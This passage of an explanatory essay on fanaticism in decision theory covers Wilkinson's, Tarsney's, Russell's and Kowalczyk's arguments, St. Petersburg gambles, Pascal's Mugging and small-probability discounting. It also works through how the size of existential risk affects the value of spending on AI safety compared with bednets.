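If you count everybody, the safe option gives a 25% chance of one life and an 18.75% chance of five, and the risky option swaps those probabilities. The chances of two, three and four are the same for both, so stochastic dominance favours the risky option. If events on the distant planet are irrelevant to your choice, the risky option must also be better when you leave the planet out. The same argument works at any odds. For a one-in-a-million chance, the prize is 1,000,001 lives and the planet's population is between zero and a million.

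In this case the gamble pays off exactly when the planet is empty. Wilkinson's own construction doesn't link the gamble to the rest of the world, but it requires much greater uncertainty about the rest of the world's value, including some chance that it is extremely bad. For any level of total value you might hope to reach, a sure gain of one life makes the difference only if the rest of the world falls short of that level by one life or less. The gamble makes the difference if it pays off and the rest of the world falls short by no more than the prize. When your uncertainty is wide enough and the prize large enough, the gamble is more likely to make the difference at every level. For a one-in-a-million chance, your uncertainty is wide enough if your beliefs follow a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very thick tails) with half its probability at least a million lives from the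 middle.

Anyone who rejects fanaticism but accepts Background Independence must therefore say that the gamble is better while you are unsure about ancient Egypt, but no better once you know the facts.

The Indology Objection turns this into a charge of inconsistency. Suppose you are uncertain how good life was in the Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists know less well than ancient Egypt. With years of research you could find out exactly. You already know that, whatever you find, you will conclude that the gamble is no better than the safe option. Yet until you do the research, you must judge the gamble better. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism. Anyone who rejects the argument has to give up stochastic dominance, Background Independence, or Negative Reflection, which is Russell's name for the principle that an option is not better now if it would not be better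 whatever you learned.

### Chances for each person

Tarsney finds another argument more compelling than the spectrum argument, though ultimately unconvincing. It begins with what each option offers each individual, and it has four premises:

- *Anteriority.* If every possible person has the same chance of each kind of life under two options, including the same chance of never existing, the options are equally good.
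- *Positive Additions.* Adding enough people with good enough lives to an outcome can make it better than any other given outcome.
- *Superdominance.* One option is better than another if each of its possible outcomes is better than each of the other's.
- *Transitivity.* This is the same principle as in the spectrum argument.

Suppose the choice is between a flourishing world for certain and a gamble that will probably leave a poor one. Positive Additions implies that adding some number of excellent lives, say ten billion, would make the poor world better than the flourishing one. Imagine a million separate groups of ten billion possible people, and a lottery that adds one of these groups, each equally likely, to the poor world. Every result is better than the flourishing world, so the lottery is better too, by Superdominance.

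In a new lottery, one result adds all the groups at once and the other 999,999 add nobody. Each possible person still has a one-in-a-million chance of an excellent life, so by Anteriority the new lottery is as good as the old one. By transitivity, it is better than getting the flourishing world for certain. But it offers only a one-in-a-million chance of ten quadrillion extra lives and will almost certainly leave the poor world as it was. With more groups, the same reasoning works for any probability above zero.

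In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk gives a related argument about rescuing people who already exist. A volcano threatens two islands, and you have one boat. You can certainly reach the small island, which has one person on it, but you have only a one-in-three chance of reaching the large island, which has four. Suppose you don't know who is on which island, and all arrangements are equally likely. Each of the five people has a 1/5 chance of being on the small island, so heading there gives each a 3/15 chance of rescue. Heading for the large island gives each a chance of 4/5 × 1/3, or 4/15, so it is better for everyone. Learning who is on each island shouldn't change which island you should go to, since it doesn't matter who is saved.

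The same reasoning favours the large island whenever the number of people there, multiplied by the chance of reaching them, exceeds the number on the small island. If that chance is one in a million, more than a million people on the large island outweigh one on the small island. Kowalczyk's argument doesn't assume the total view, and people who ignore tiny probabilities in their own lives can accept it, because each person only has to prefer a greater chance of rescue to a smaller one. But it conflicts with ignoring tiny probabilities when judging what is best overall. The conclusion applies only to rescues, and concerns what is better, not what anyone ought to do.

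People who think that no amount of happiness can make up for certain kinds of suffering will reject Positive Additions. But they can still accept the corresponding premise for negative fanaticism, that adding enough miserable lives can make an outcome worse than any other. For them, the argument still supports giving great weight to tiny risks of astronomical suffering.

Tarsney rejects Anteriority instead, and gives a case in which it seems wrong. A black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years, and humanity has the resources to build only one of two starships that could carry a few survivors to another star. Design 1 works only if the universe is vast, in which case it almost certainly contains millions of other civilisations. Design 2 works only if the universe is small, in which case it probably contains no other life. The two possibilities are equally likely, and the choice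 makes no difference to any individual's chances. Anteriority implies that the designs are equally good. Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer Design 2, even at some extra cost, because it greatly lowers the chance of a universe without intelligent life.

This preference depends on civilisations that the choice cannot affect, which is what Wilkinson finds absurd about the Egyptian case. Much of the disagreement is about whether someone may reasonably care that the world as a whole turns out well enough, or must consider only the differences their own choice could make.

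### Intuition and the long run

Many people think fanaticism is too counterintuitive to be true. Tarsney imagines a choice between the certainty of hundreds of millions of years of prosperity, justice and happiness, and a gamble that has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of leading to something even better but otherwise immediately ends all life on Earth. Fanaticism implies that we should take the gamble if the better future is good enough.

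Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings are a reason to be less confident in the intuition against fanaticism. But the people in these studies went wrong by treating 1% as zero, and it may not be a mistake to treat 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ that way.

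Kowalczyk offers a more charitable explanation. Suppose a reliable expert tells you that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number of lives saved is 1.25. But if the expert's estimate could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true expected number could be from 0.25 to 2.25. You should then be unsure whether the donation is better than saving one life for certain, even if fanaticism is true. On this account, unease about a particular gamble is often justified but is not evidence against fanaticism.

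A different objection, from the philosopher Bradley Monton, is that people don't live long enough to take a one-in-a-billion gamble a billion times, so they can't rely on the common defence that expected value pays off in the long run. Wilkinson answers that how well the world goes depends on the choices of a great many people, whose results will average out even if one person's don't. This only works if the gambles are independent, and gifts aimed at preventing the same extinction are not, because all the donors share one outcome, humanity's survival or extinction.

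### The St. Petersburg gamble

A more systematic objection comes from an eighteenth-century puzzle. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and creates two happy lives if this takes one toss, four if it takes two, eight if it takes three, and so on. The expected number of lives is ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. The gamble is therefore worth more than any number of lives it could produce. As *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) notes, many decision theorists have concluded from such gambles that unbounded utility is irrational, while others have kept unbounded utility and stopped assigning these gambles numerical expected values.

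Fanaticism is enough to create the puzzle, so giving up expected value does not remove it. If fanaticism is true, then for any good outcome A there is some B such that a one-in-four chance of B is better than A for certain, some C such that a one-in-eight chance of C is better than B for certain, and so on. Suppose a gamble gives A if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, B if on the second, C if on the third, and so on. By stochastic dominance and transitivity, this gamble is better than each of its possible outcomes.

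Someone with such preferences will sometimes pay for something they could have had for free. Decision theorists call a series of offers that exploits this a money pump. In Kosonen's version, you hold a ticket for a slightly improved St. Petersburg gamble, which creates one extra life whatever happens. Once you learn the result, you can pay $100 to exchange it for a new, ordinary St. Petersburg gamble. You know you will accept, because any finite result is worse than the gamble. Before the coin is tossed, however, you can pay $50 to rule out the exchange. You pay, because keeping the improved gamble for $50 is better than ending up with the ordinary one for $100. But you could have kept the improved gamble for free by turning down both offers.

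Tarsney gives a similar case and considers it quite a strong argument against fanaticism. A fanatic could reply that you should decide at the start to refuse the exchange and stick to that plan, but Tarsney doubts that a past decision has the authority to override preferences you now hold for good reasons. He thinks the fanatic does better to deny that a rational person can always avoid choices certain to turn out worse than an available alternative. If sound principles require fanaticism, being unable to bind your later self is unfortunate but doesn't prove that you are irrational. This reply is only as strong as the positive arguments for fanaticism, and gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes cause problems for those arguments too.

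### When the premises contradict one another

The argument from the distant planet assumes that a gamble elsewhere, which you can't affect, makes no difference to which of your options is better. This principle is called separability. Russell proves that it contradicts stochastic dominance if the number of happy lives is all that matters. Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, gives a simple version of the proof. Suppose that Heads is a ticket that gives you a St. Petersburg gamble if a separate coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and that Tails does the reverse. The two tickets offer the same chances of the same results, so they are equally good. Now suppose that a distant planet also holds Heads, and that its results always match those of your gamble. The table shows the probability of each total number of lives:

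| Your ticket | 0 lives | 2 lives | 4 lives | 8 lives | 16 lives, and so on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 … |
| Tails | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 … |

Tails is now clearly better, so the distant gamble has broken the tie.

The Indology Objection faces the same problem. Take an ordinary St. Petersburg gamble and an independent, improved one that creates one extra life. The improved gamble is better by stochastic dominance. But once you learn its result, whatever it is, you will judge it worse than the unplayed ordinary gamble. Fanatics therefore also make judgements they know they would reverse if they learned more. Russell concludes that stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection, two of the premises Wilkinson used to support fanaticism, together imply that fanaticism is false.

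Arguments that start from each person's chances also break down. Kowalczyk imagines an infinite row of people in danger and two rescue plans. Each plan saves one person with probability 1/3, two with probability 2/9, four with probability 4/27, and so on. The plans seem equally good because they have the same chances of saving any given number of people, but they save different people. The first person in the row is certain to survive under one plan and certain to die under the other, the second has a 2/3 chance instead of 1/3, the next two have 4/9 instead of 2/9, and so on, so the first plan is better for everybody. Tarsney likewise shows that Anteriority and Superdominance conflict once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes.

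A fanatic can restrict these principles to gambles with finitely many outcomes, where no contradiction arises and the arguments for fanaticism still work. Russell worries that the reasons for believing the restricted principles support the unrestricted ones equally well. For example, if what happens on a distant planet is irrelevant, it should be irrelevant no matter how many outcomes are possible there.

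Kowalczyk responds with an analogy from mathematics. Galileo noticed that there seem to be fewer square numbers than whole numbers, because only some whole numbers are squares, but also equally many, because each whole number has exactly one square. Both ways of comparing sizes work for finite collections, and there may be no fact about which is correct for infinite ones. Similarly, there may be no fact about which moral principle fails in infinite cases. Fanaticism would be true whichever principle failed, because the argument for it uses only finite cases.

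In a later defence, Wilkinson weakens separability in another way, so that you can ignore a distant gamble only if its results are statistically independent of your own. This weaker principle does not apply to the Heads and Tails tickets, because the distant planet's results depend on the same coin as yours. The main argument for fanaticism still works, because the uncertain history of ancient Egypt is independent of your gamble's results.

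Wilkinson argues for this from a principle about learning. Suppose that every possible answer to some question would leave you with the same two options, except for a fixed amount added to or subtracted from all their outcomes. If you would rank the options the same way whatever the answer, you should rank them that way without knowing it. This principle is weaker than Negative Reflection, and it does not lead to the contradiction about the two St. Petersburg gambles, because learning the result of one gamble does more than shift both options by a fixed amount.

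The defence avoids Russell's contradiction, but together with stochastic dominance, the new principle implies nearly all the verdicts of expected value theory. It therefore rules out almost any aversion to risk about how well the world goes. Anyone who would pay extra for Design 2 in Tarsney's starship case has to reject the principle.

Russell thinks that rejecting fanaticism has problems too. Someone who keeps stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection must reject fanaticism and also give up one of two other attractive ideas, either Background Independence or the claim that a large enough gain or loss in one part of the universe can always make up for a change elsewhere.

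A utility function that avoids fanaticism about great goods may still lead to fanaticism about great harms. Russell considers a function on which a world with n happy lives has a utility of −2⁻ⁿ. It satisfies Background Independence, and because utility can never rise above zero, no tiny chance of a great good can outweigh every sure benefit. But if negative values of n represent unhappy lives, Background Independence requires the same formula to apply to them, so utility has no lower limit. Ten unhappy lives then have a utility of −1,024 and thirty have a utility of about −1.07 billion, so a one-in-a-million risk of thirty unhappy lives is worse than ten for certain.

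## Rules that give tiny probabilities less weight, and what they say about real choices

The two main ways to stop tiny probabilities from having unlimited weight are to ignore outcomes that are improbable enough, or to limit how much any outcome counts, however large it is. Both avoid the troubling conclusion in Dyson's Wager but lead to strange conclusions in other cases.

### Ignoring small probabilities

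Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the first method in 1714 to solve the St. Petersburg gamble, and Bradley Monton revived it in 2019 under the name Nicolausian discounting. Monton holds that we should discount very small probabilities "down to zero" when making decisions (quoted in Pruss 2022, *How to discount small probabilities*). Kosonen says in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that the simplest way to do this is to assume the very improbable outcomes won't happen and then maximise expected utility over the rest. In Dyson's Wager, you would then ignore the 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance and buy the bednets.

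The rule needs a threshold. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview about Kosonen's work, mentions that the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in ten thousand. Any exact figure seems arbitrary, and Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* adds that the principles of good choice are unlikely to change at a particular probability. With a threshold of one in a million, a 1 in 999,999 chance of saving a billion people is worth about as much as saving a thousand people for certain, but a 1 in 1,000,001 chance is worth nothing.

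A deeper problem is that the verdict depends on how finely you divide the outcomes. Pruss imagines a game that pays K dollars, where K is a random whole number between −1 and some very large number. Suppose the largest prize is $2 million and you ignore any outcome with a probability below one in a million. The average prize is about $1 million, and the most you can lose is a dollar. But each individual prize has a probability of about one in 2 million, so you ignore them all and have no reason to play. If you instead divide the prizes into those above and below $1 million, each group has a probability of about one half and you ignore neither. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that rules that ignore improbable states of the world cannot avoid this dependence. The same problem arises with catastrophes, since a 1% chance of extinction this century is far above the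 threshold, but the chance in any particular hour averages only about 1 in 88 million.

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek attributes to the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs another objection, that people who ignore small probabilities will turn down long shots worth taking and also accept terrible risks for trivial rewards. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million should press a button that gives them a dollar and has a 1 in 2 million chance of killing everyone on Earth. If people press it 2 million times, ignoring the risk each time, the chance that everyone dies is about 63%.

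Some versions of the rule avoid the problem of dividing outcomes. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, considers tail discounting the most promising of these. Under tail discounting, you rank an option's possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore a small share of the probability at each end, such as 0.01%. In Pruss's game, this removes about 200 prizes from each end and leaves the average almost unchanged, so you should play.

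Kosonen objects that rules like this are vulnerable to money pumps. Suppose you can save 40 people for certain or take a 0.015% chance of saving a million. Tail discounting removes the best 0.01%, leaving a 0.005% chance of saving a million, which is worth 50 lives, so you prefer the gamble. Now suppose a coin toss will first decide whether you get to save anyone. The gamble's chance of success falls to 0.0075%, which tail discounting ignores entirely, while the safe option is still worth about 20 lives. Before the toss, you therefore prefer the safe option, but you know you will switch to the gamble if the toss goes well, so you would pay to commit yourself to the safe option.

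### Limiting utility

Bounded utility gives a small probability its full weight but caps the value of the outcome. With the earlier function, n/(n + 1,000,000), a one-in-10-billion chance of saving 10²⁴ lives is worth a ten-thousandth as much as saving one life for certain.

Beckstead and Thomas object that theories like this are timid. For example, you might have to choose between saving a billion people for certain and a 99.9% chance of saving 10²⁴. The certain rescue has a utility of 0.999001, and the gamble has an expected utility of just under 0.999. Under this theory, you should therefore choose the certain rescue, even though the gamble would almost certainly save a million billion times as many people.

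The same theory encourages recklessness when utility is close to a lower limit. Suppose n lives of misery have a utility of −n/(n + 1,000,000). A billion miserable lives for certain then have a utility of −0.999001, slightly worse than a 99.9% chance of 10²⁴ of them. On this theory, you should take a 99.9% chance of astronomical suffering to get a 0.1% chance of avoiding the billion miserable lives. Anyone concerned about s-risks will find that hard to accept.

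Raising the limits avoids these particular verdicts, but it also makes long shots worth taking again. If you replace the million in the formula with 10³⁰, utility rises almost in proportion to lives saved, up to 10²⁴ lives, and the one-in-10-billion gamble becomes far better than saving one life. Kosonen points out that a bounded theory with a high enough ceiling can still have implications that seem fanatical.

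### Small probabilities and small differences

The examples so far have measured the good that the donor herself does. Tarsney argues that what matters is how well the world goes, and that this changes how we should describe most real choices. A voter's preferred candidate might already have a 50% chance of winning, and her vote raises it very slightly. Likewise, humanity might survive or go extinct whatever a donor does, and her gift slightly changes the chances. In both cases, each outcome has a substantial probability, and only the difference one person makes is small.

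Rules that ignore small probabilities can still count small changes in probability. Suppose the total risk of extinction is 10%, extinction is the worst possible outcome, and a donation lowers the risk to 9.9999999%. Tail discounting ignores the worst 0.01% of outcomes, but the donation changes what happens around the 10th percentile, so it counts in full. If the total risk were 0.005%, extinction would fall within the ignored tail, and even eliminating the risk would count for nothing. Under this rule, whether to pay for asteroid detection can depend on how likely humanity is to go extinct from other causes.

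Bounded utility can favour long shots more than expected value does. Suppose that a history with n good lives has a utility of n/(n + 10¹²), and that about 10¹¹ people have lived so far but the total will reach 10¹⁴ if humanity survives. Extinction then has a utility of about 0.09 and survival about 0.99. If the risk of extinction is 0.01%, saving one life raises expected utility by only about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶, because it will almost certainly be one more life in an enormous history. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a quadrillion raises expected utility by about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, five times as much. Expected value favours saving the one life instead, because a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of 10¹⁴ lives is worth only a tenth of a life.

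Tarsney explains that improvements count for less and less as the world's value approaches the upper limit. On the function above, an extra life is worth more than 8,000 times as much if humanity goes extinct as if it survives. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a bounded theory can therefore prefer a tiny chance of helping some people in a bad world to a much greater chance of helping the same people in a good one.

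### A ban that leads in a circle

You might rule out such long shots in general by adopting the principle that a large enough sure improvement is always better than a small enough shift in probability between outcomes, whatever the outcomes. Tarsney proves that this principle leads to a cycle of preferences.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states of the world, and a principle says that a sure gain of 1 always beats a one-in-1,000 shift in probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Start with a value of 0 in every state. The first step adds 1 to every state but takes 2,000 from the first state. The principle favours this step because the loss affects only one state in a thousand. The second step adds another 1 to every state and takes 2,000 from the second state, and so on.

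| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | … | State 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | … | 0 |
| After 1 step | −1,999 | 1 | 1 | … | 1 |
| After 2 steps | −1,998 | −1,998 | 2 | … | 2 |
| After 3 steps | −1,997 | −1,997 | −1,997 | … | 3 |
| After 1,000 steps | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | … | −1,000 |

After 1,000 steps, every state has gained 1,000 and lost 2,000. You preferred each option to the one before, but the last is certain to be 1,000 worse than the first. Since you must also prefer the first to the last, your preferences form a cycle. Someone who follows expected value would refuse the first step, because its gain of 1 in every state is smaller than its expected loss of 2.

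Apart from the principle itself, the proof needs only three assumptions: any outcome could be better, a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one for certain, and preferences do not form cycles. These are much weaker than the assumptions behind the arguments for fanaticism. Tarsney thinks the third is the easiest to give up, because a very low threshold creates only very long cycles. If you ignore differences in probability below 10⁻¹⁵, you need not have a cycle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps. He still considers cyclic preferences a very serious drawback.

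He compares the proof to one of Parfit's arguments about adding up benefits to different people. Suppose giving one person an extra year of life is always better than giving everyone in some group an extra minute. If the group has a million people and you give each of them a year in turn, each ends up with one extra year. If you had chosen the minutes every time, each would have gained a million minutes, or nearly two years. You can resist some arguments of this kind by denying that many small benefits add up to a large one, but a thousand probability shifts of one in a thousand undeniably add up to certainty.

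Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, raises a similar problem for small-probability discounting. In some gambles every outcome is improbable but none should be ignored, so the rule must distinguish these gambles from the ones it is meant to handle. Cibinel argues that any way of doing this will either give fanatical verdicts or create cycles. Tarsney's proof extends the problem from discounting to every rule that bans small shifts. A bounded theory escapes the cycle if its utility keeps rising towards the limit, but only because it accepts some of the long shots the ban was supposed to exclude.

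### What a reasonable person may prefer

Tarsney concludes that rationality requires neither fanaticism nor a general ban on it. A rational person can maximise the expectation of a bounded utility function, with the limits set as high or as low as they like. They can also have incomplete preferences, so that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor consider them equally good. They cannot be a complete fanatic, because of the money pump based on the St. Petersburg gamble, and they cannot accept the general ban, because of the cycle.

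Tarsney shows how incomplete preferences can avoid the cycle. Suppose your only initial preference among the options in the table is for the start over the end. Each step you take commits you to ranking the new option at least as high as the old one. After 999 steps you have to refuse the last one, because taking it would contradict your earlier commitments. You avoid a certain loss, but you still have a 99.9% chance of ending up 1,001 worse off than at the start. Tarsney allows that going this far might be unreasonable, though he does not think it obviously irrational.

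*Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) argues that someone unsure which of these theories is correct should mostly behave like a fanatic. Suppose you think it equally likely that value has an upper limit and that it doesn't. Gaining 10 billion units of value if there is no limit seems better than gaining 50,000 units if there is one. For a fanatic, a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of infinite value if there is no limit is better still. By transitivity, this tiny chance is better than the 50,000 units, and the same reasoning applies even if you think fanaticism is very probably false.

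Michael O'Connor, commenting on the essay, objects that it treats value as something you can count in the same units under every theory. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the argument needs only some cases in which an outcome under one theory is clearly more important than an outcome under another, not a common unit. Even if we accept those comparisons, the argument works only if we combine the theories in a way that lets a tiny chance outweigh everything else, and a person who doubts fanaticism can doubt this step for the same reason.

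### Uncertainty about the rest of the world

Tarsney's view allows many attitudes to risk, but he thinks people have less freedom in practice. Nobody knows how much value the parts of the world they can't affect contain, such as the lives of past people and animals. As in the distant-planet case, this background uncertainty can make a gamble stochastically dominate a safe option. Tarsney proves that with enough background uncertainty of the right kind, the option with the greater expected value becomes dominant. But for any given amount of uncertainty, some differences in probability are too small for this to happen, whatever the stakes.

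Suppose you can either do a fixed amount of good for certain or take a small chance of doing astronomically more. Under Tarsney's assumptions, the gamble dominates if its chance of success is greater than roughly the sure good divided by the spread of your background uncertainty. The spread is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of your estimate of the world's background value. For example, a donor with $10,000 can save about 2.5 lives with bednets. If the spread is a billion lives, the gamble must have a better than 1 in 400 million chance of success. If she gives the money to AI safety instead, her chance of preventing a catastrophe is 1 in 10 billion, which is too small for the gamble to dominate.

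Tarsney thinks that uncertainty about past human lives alone produces a spread in the billions, and that including animals makes it much larger. Vertebrates have vastly outnumbered humans, and we don't know whether their lives were good on balance. If including them widened the spread to the equivalent of 100 trillion human lives, the threshold would fall to 1 in 40 trillion. The donor's gamble would then dominate even if only one in a hundred of the futures she might save were astronomically good. The threshold lies between Tarsney's cautious and optimistic estimates of the chance that a $3,500 gift would succeed. He thinks the gamble very likely dominates in such cases.

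If this is correct, anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and an impartial sum of value should often choose the long shot, even if they use bounded utility or tail discounting. Someone who doesn't add animals' welfare to people's has a much smaller spread and is freer to choose the bednets.

The argument doesn't justify every sacrifice. You might unknowingly be the first carrier of a pathogen that could wipe out humanity. If the future at stake is large enough, maximizing expected value could require you to give up restaurants and concerts and wear protective equipment to work. Tarsney thinks the chance that these precautions would prevent extinction is probably too small, relative to the sacrifice, for stochastic dominance to require them.

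### Pascal's Mugging

In Bostrom's Pascal's Mugging, a mugger without a weapon asks for your wallet and promises to return with an enormous reward. If you say the chance that he will keep his word is one in a quadrillion, he promises something worth ten quadrillion times as much as your wallet. Handing it over then has an expected return of ten times the wallet's value. Bostrom intended this to show that the standard expected value rule leads to absurd conclusions.

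One reply is that larger promises are less believable. If the probability that the mugger will deliver falls at least as fast as the reward grows, he gains nothing by raising his offer. In Bostrom's version, the mugger makes this reply harder by asking for a probability before he names the reward. You can revise your answer when you hear the promise, but you still need a reason to think the new probability is low enough to offset the reward.

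Kaczmarek thinks the problem is the kind of possibility, rather than its low probability. He compares two offers that would each cost you your pocket change. In one, a stranger promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord promises to release medicine that will save millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, many people would refuse the first and accept the second. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but unlike magic, it fits our understanding of how the world works.

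The first version of Kaczmarek's rule lets you ignore any possibility that would require a large enough change to your understanding of the world. But suppose you consider two competing theories of physics equally likely. One implies that switching on a device in your garage will destroy the world, and the other implies that this is physically impossible. You still shouldn't switch the device on. Kaczmarek therefore limits the rule to outcomes that are possible only on theories you consider very improbable, even taken together.

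His rule lets you refuse the mugger but not ignore an asteroid strike, which is rare but requires no change to known physics. It might also let you ignore Dyson's Wager, because the wager depends on the universe having a structure it probably lacks. Rethink Priorities similarly distinguishes rounding down a low objective chance from rounding down a low credence that reflects uncertainty about what the world is like. Rounding down the credence is easier to defend when we have little idea how to set it.

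### One donor and a whole society

Greaves and MacAskill defend their argument against the charge of fanaticism by pointing to everyday precautions. People sensibly wear helmets and seatbelts to avoid risks of around one in a million, and $1 billion spent on AI safety would, on their assumptions, lower the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that these precautions are sensible, but denies that they justify arbitrarily large sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough benefit. Wearing a seatbelt habitually lowers the total risk from many journeys. If each journey has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash, a person who makes 1,000 journeys a year for 50 years has about a 5% chance of dying in a crash.

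A donor's giving doesn't add up in the same way. If she gives $10,000 to AI safety every year for 40 years, she lowers the risk of catastrophe by only 1 in 250 million. The seatbelt comparison therefore fits a government or a large foundation much better than it fits her.

A large total risk doesn't mean that any one person can change it much, although people sometimes cite it to defend small gifts. One large estimate comes from Evan Hubinger, the alignment science lead at the AI company Anthropic, who personally put the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10% while judging current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). For the effect of a gift, the table uses Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $1 billion would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen.

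| Spending on AI safety | Reduction if total risk is 0.1% | Reduction if total risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion from society | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $10,000 from one donor | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million |

If we apply Buffon's threshold to the change that spending makes, society should ignore the one-in-100,000 reduction but act on the one-in-1,000 reduction, and the donor should ignore her own effect in both cases. If we apply it to the total risk instead, both levels of risk are large enough to count.

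According to Thornley's summary, Kosonen considers the objection that individuals should ignore existential risks because they are so unlikely to make a difference. She replies that people collectively have a non-negligible chance of preventing extinction, and she too uses the figure of one in 100,000 for $1 billion. We have good reason to consider everyone's choices together. If eight billion people each ignore a one-in-a-million chance of being killed by some product because they consider the risk too small to matter, about 8,000 of them will die.

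Voting is a more familiar case. Suppose your vote has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would do $100 worth of good for each of 300 million people. The expected benefit is $3,000, which is well worth an hour of your time. If all of that candidate's supporters ignore such a small chance, the candidate will lose.

But unlike voters, who together are certain to decide the election, donors may well achieve nothing even together. If 100,000 people each give $10,000, they raise the full $1 billion, and on Greaves and MacAskill's figures there is still a 99.999% chance that their money prevents no catastrophe. Acting together helps if you worry that your own share is too small, but not much if you want to be confident that the money will do some good.

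Some donors choose bednets because they are averse to making no difference. This aversion can conflict with caution about how well the world goes. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether other people rescue ten victims of a disaster or none. You can pay for a rescue that saves four more people either way, or for a backup that saves ten people only if the others fail. Fourteen or four people survive if you choose the first, and ten survive for certain if you choose the backup. Someone who wants to be sure of making a difference will choose the first, but it saves fewer people on average and leaves the total less certain. Work on existential risk is like the backup, because it matters only if the world would otherwise have gone very badly.

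Tarsney also suggests that we may be unable to avoid affecting the risk of catastrophe. If history is sensitive enough to small changes, every choice has a substantial chance of causing an existential catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. Buying bednets would then also be a gamble with humanity's future, and the donor could only try to slightly improve the balance of those chances.

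## How long an effect lasts and how much a saved future is worth

The number of lives saved by preventing extinction depends on how long humanity survives afterwards. If another catastrophe is likely to follow soon, few people will live in the saved future, however many the galaxy could hold. Many people who worry most about extinction believe the risk is high. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and the median estimate at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risks was a 19% chance of extinction by 2100. If the risk were 20% in every century, humanity would last about five centuries on average. At 10 billion lives a century, that is 50 billion lives, compared with 10²⁴ in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate.

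### Constant risk

The philosopher David Thorstad works this out in general in *High risk, low reward*. Suppose each century is worth v if humanity survives it, the probability of extinction is r in every century, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

That is four centuries' worth of value if r is 20%, and 999 if r is 0.1%.

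Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks as they were. The probability of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gets v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. The expected gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but shortens the future people save in the same proportion. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Removing it entirely is worth only one century.

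On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety cuts the probability of catastrophe by a fixed 1 in 100,000, so the gain here is that cut multiplied by v/r. With 10 billion lives a century and a 20% risk, v/r is 50 billion lives. The $1 billion therefore saves 500,000 lives, or 0.05 per $100, compared with a trillion per $100 on the main longtermist estimate. That is still more than bednets, which save 0.025 per $100, but only by a factor of two. With the same 10 billion lives a century and 20% risk, pandemic preparedness saves about 1/2,800 as many lives per dollar as bednets.

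This comparison is a little unfair to AI safety, because it combines a 20% total risk with only a 0.1% risk from AI. Someone who thinks that AI accounts for half of the 20%, and that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes, should expect AI safety spending to save 5 lives per $100, 200 times as many as bednets. But one in five of those lives would be lived this century, so the far-future benefit is only four times the near-term one, and strong longtermism requires a much larger ratio.

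Thorstad considers several ways the value of reducing risk could be higher. One is that later centuries are worth more than this one, because populations grow or lives improve. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk and what the results imply for Greaves and MacAskill's AI safety figure.

| Value of the nth century | Removing a tenth of the risk, if it is 0.2% a century | Removing a tenth of the risk, if it is 20% a century | Lives per $100 of AI safety at 20% risk |
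|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.05 |
| n × v | 50v | 0.5v | 0.25 |
| n² × v | 49,950v | 4.5v | 2.3 |
| n³ × v | 75 million v | 60.5v | 30 |

If the value of each century grows over time, pessimism about risk weakens the case for reducing it, and faster growth weakens it further. Being able to lower the risk in every century doesn't help the case much either. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

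But the future could still be worth a lot under a high constant risk if the population grew suddenly. Suppose people fill the Solar System 5,000 years from now, with Newberry's 20 quintillion lives a century. If they survive this century and then face a 20% risk each century, their chance of lasting until then is about 1 in 56,000. But they could then expect another 10²⁰ lives, so $100 spent on AI safety would save about 1,800 lives. If filling the Solar System took 10,000 years instead, those later lives would add only about 0.025 lives saved per $100, as many as bednets save.

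### The time of perils

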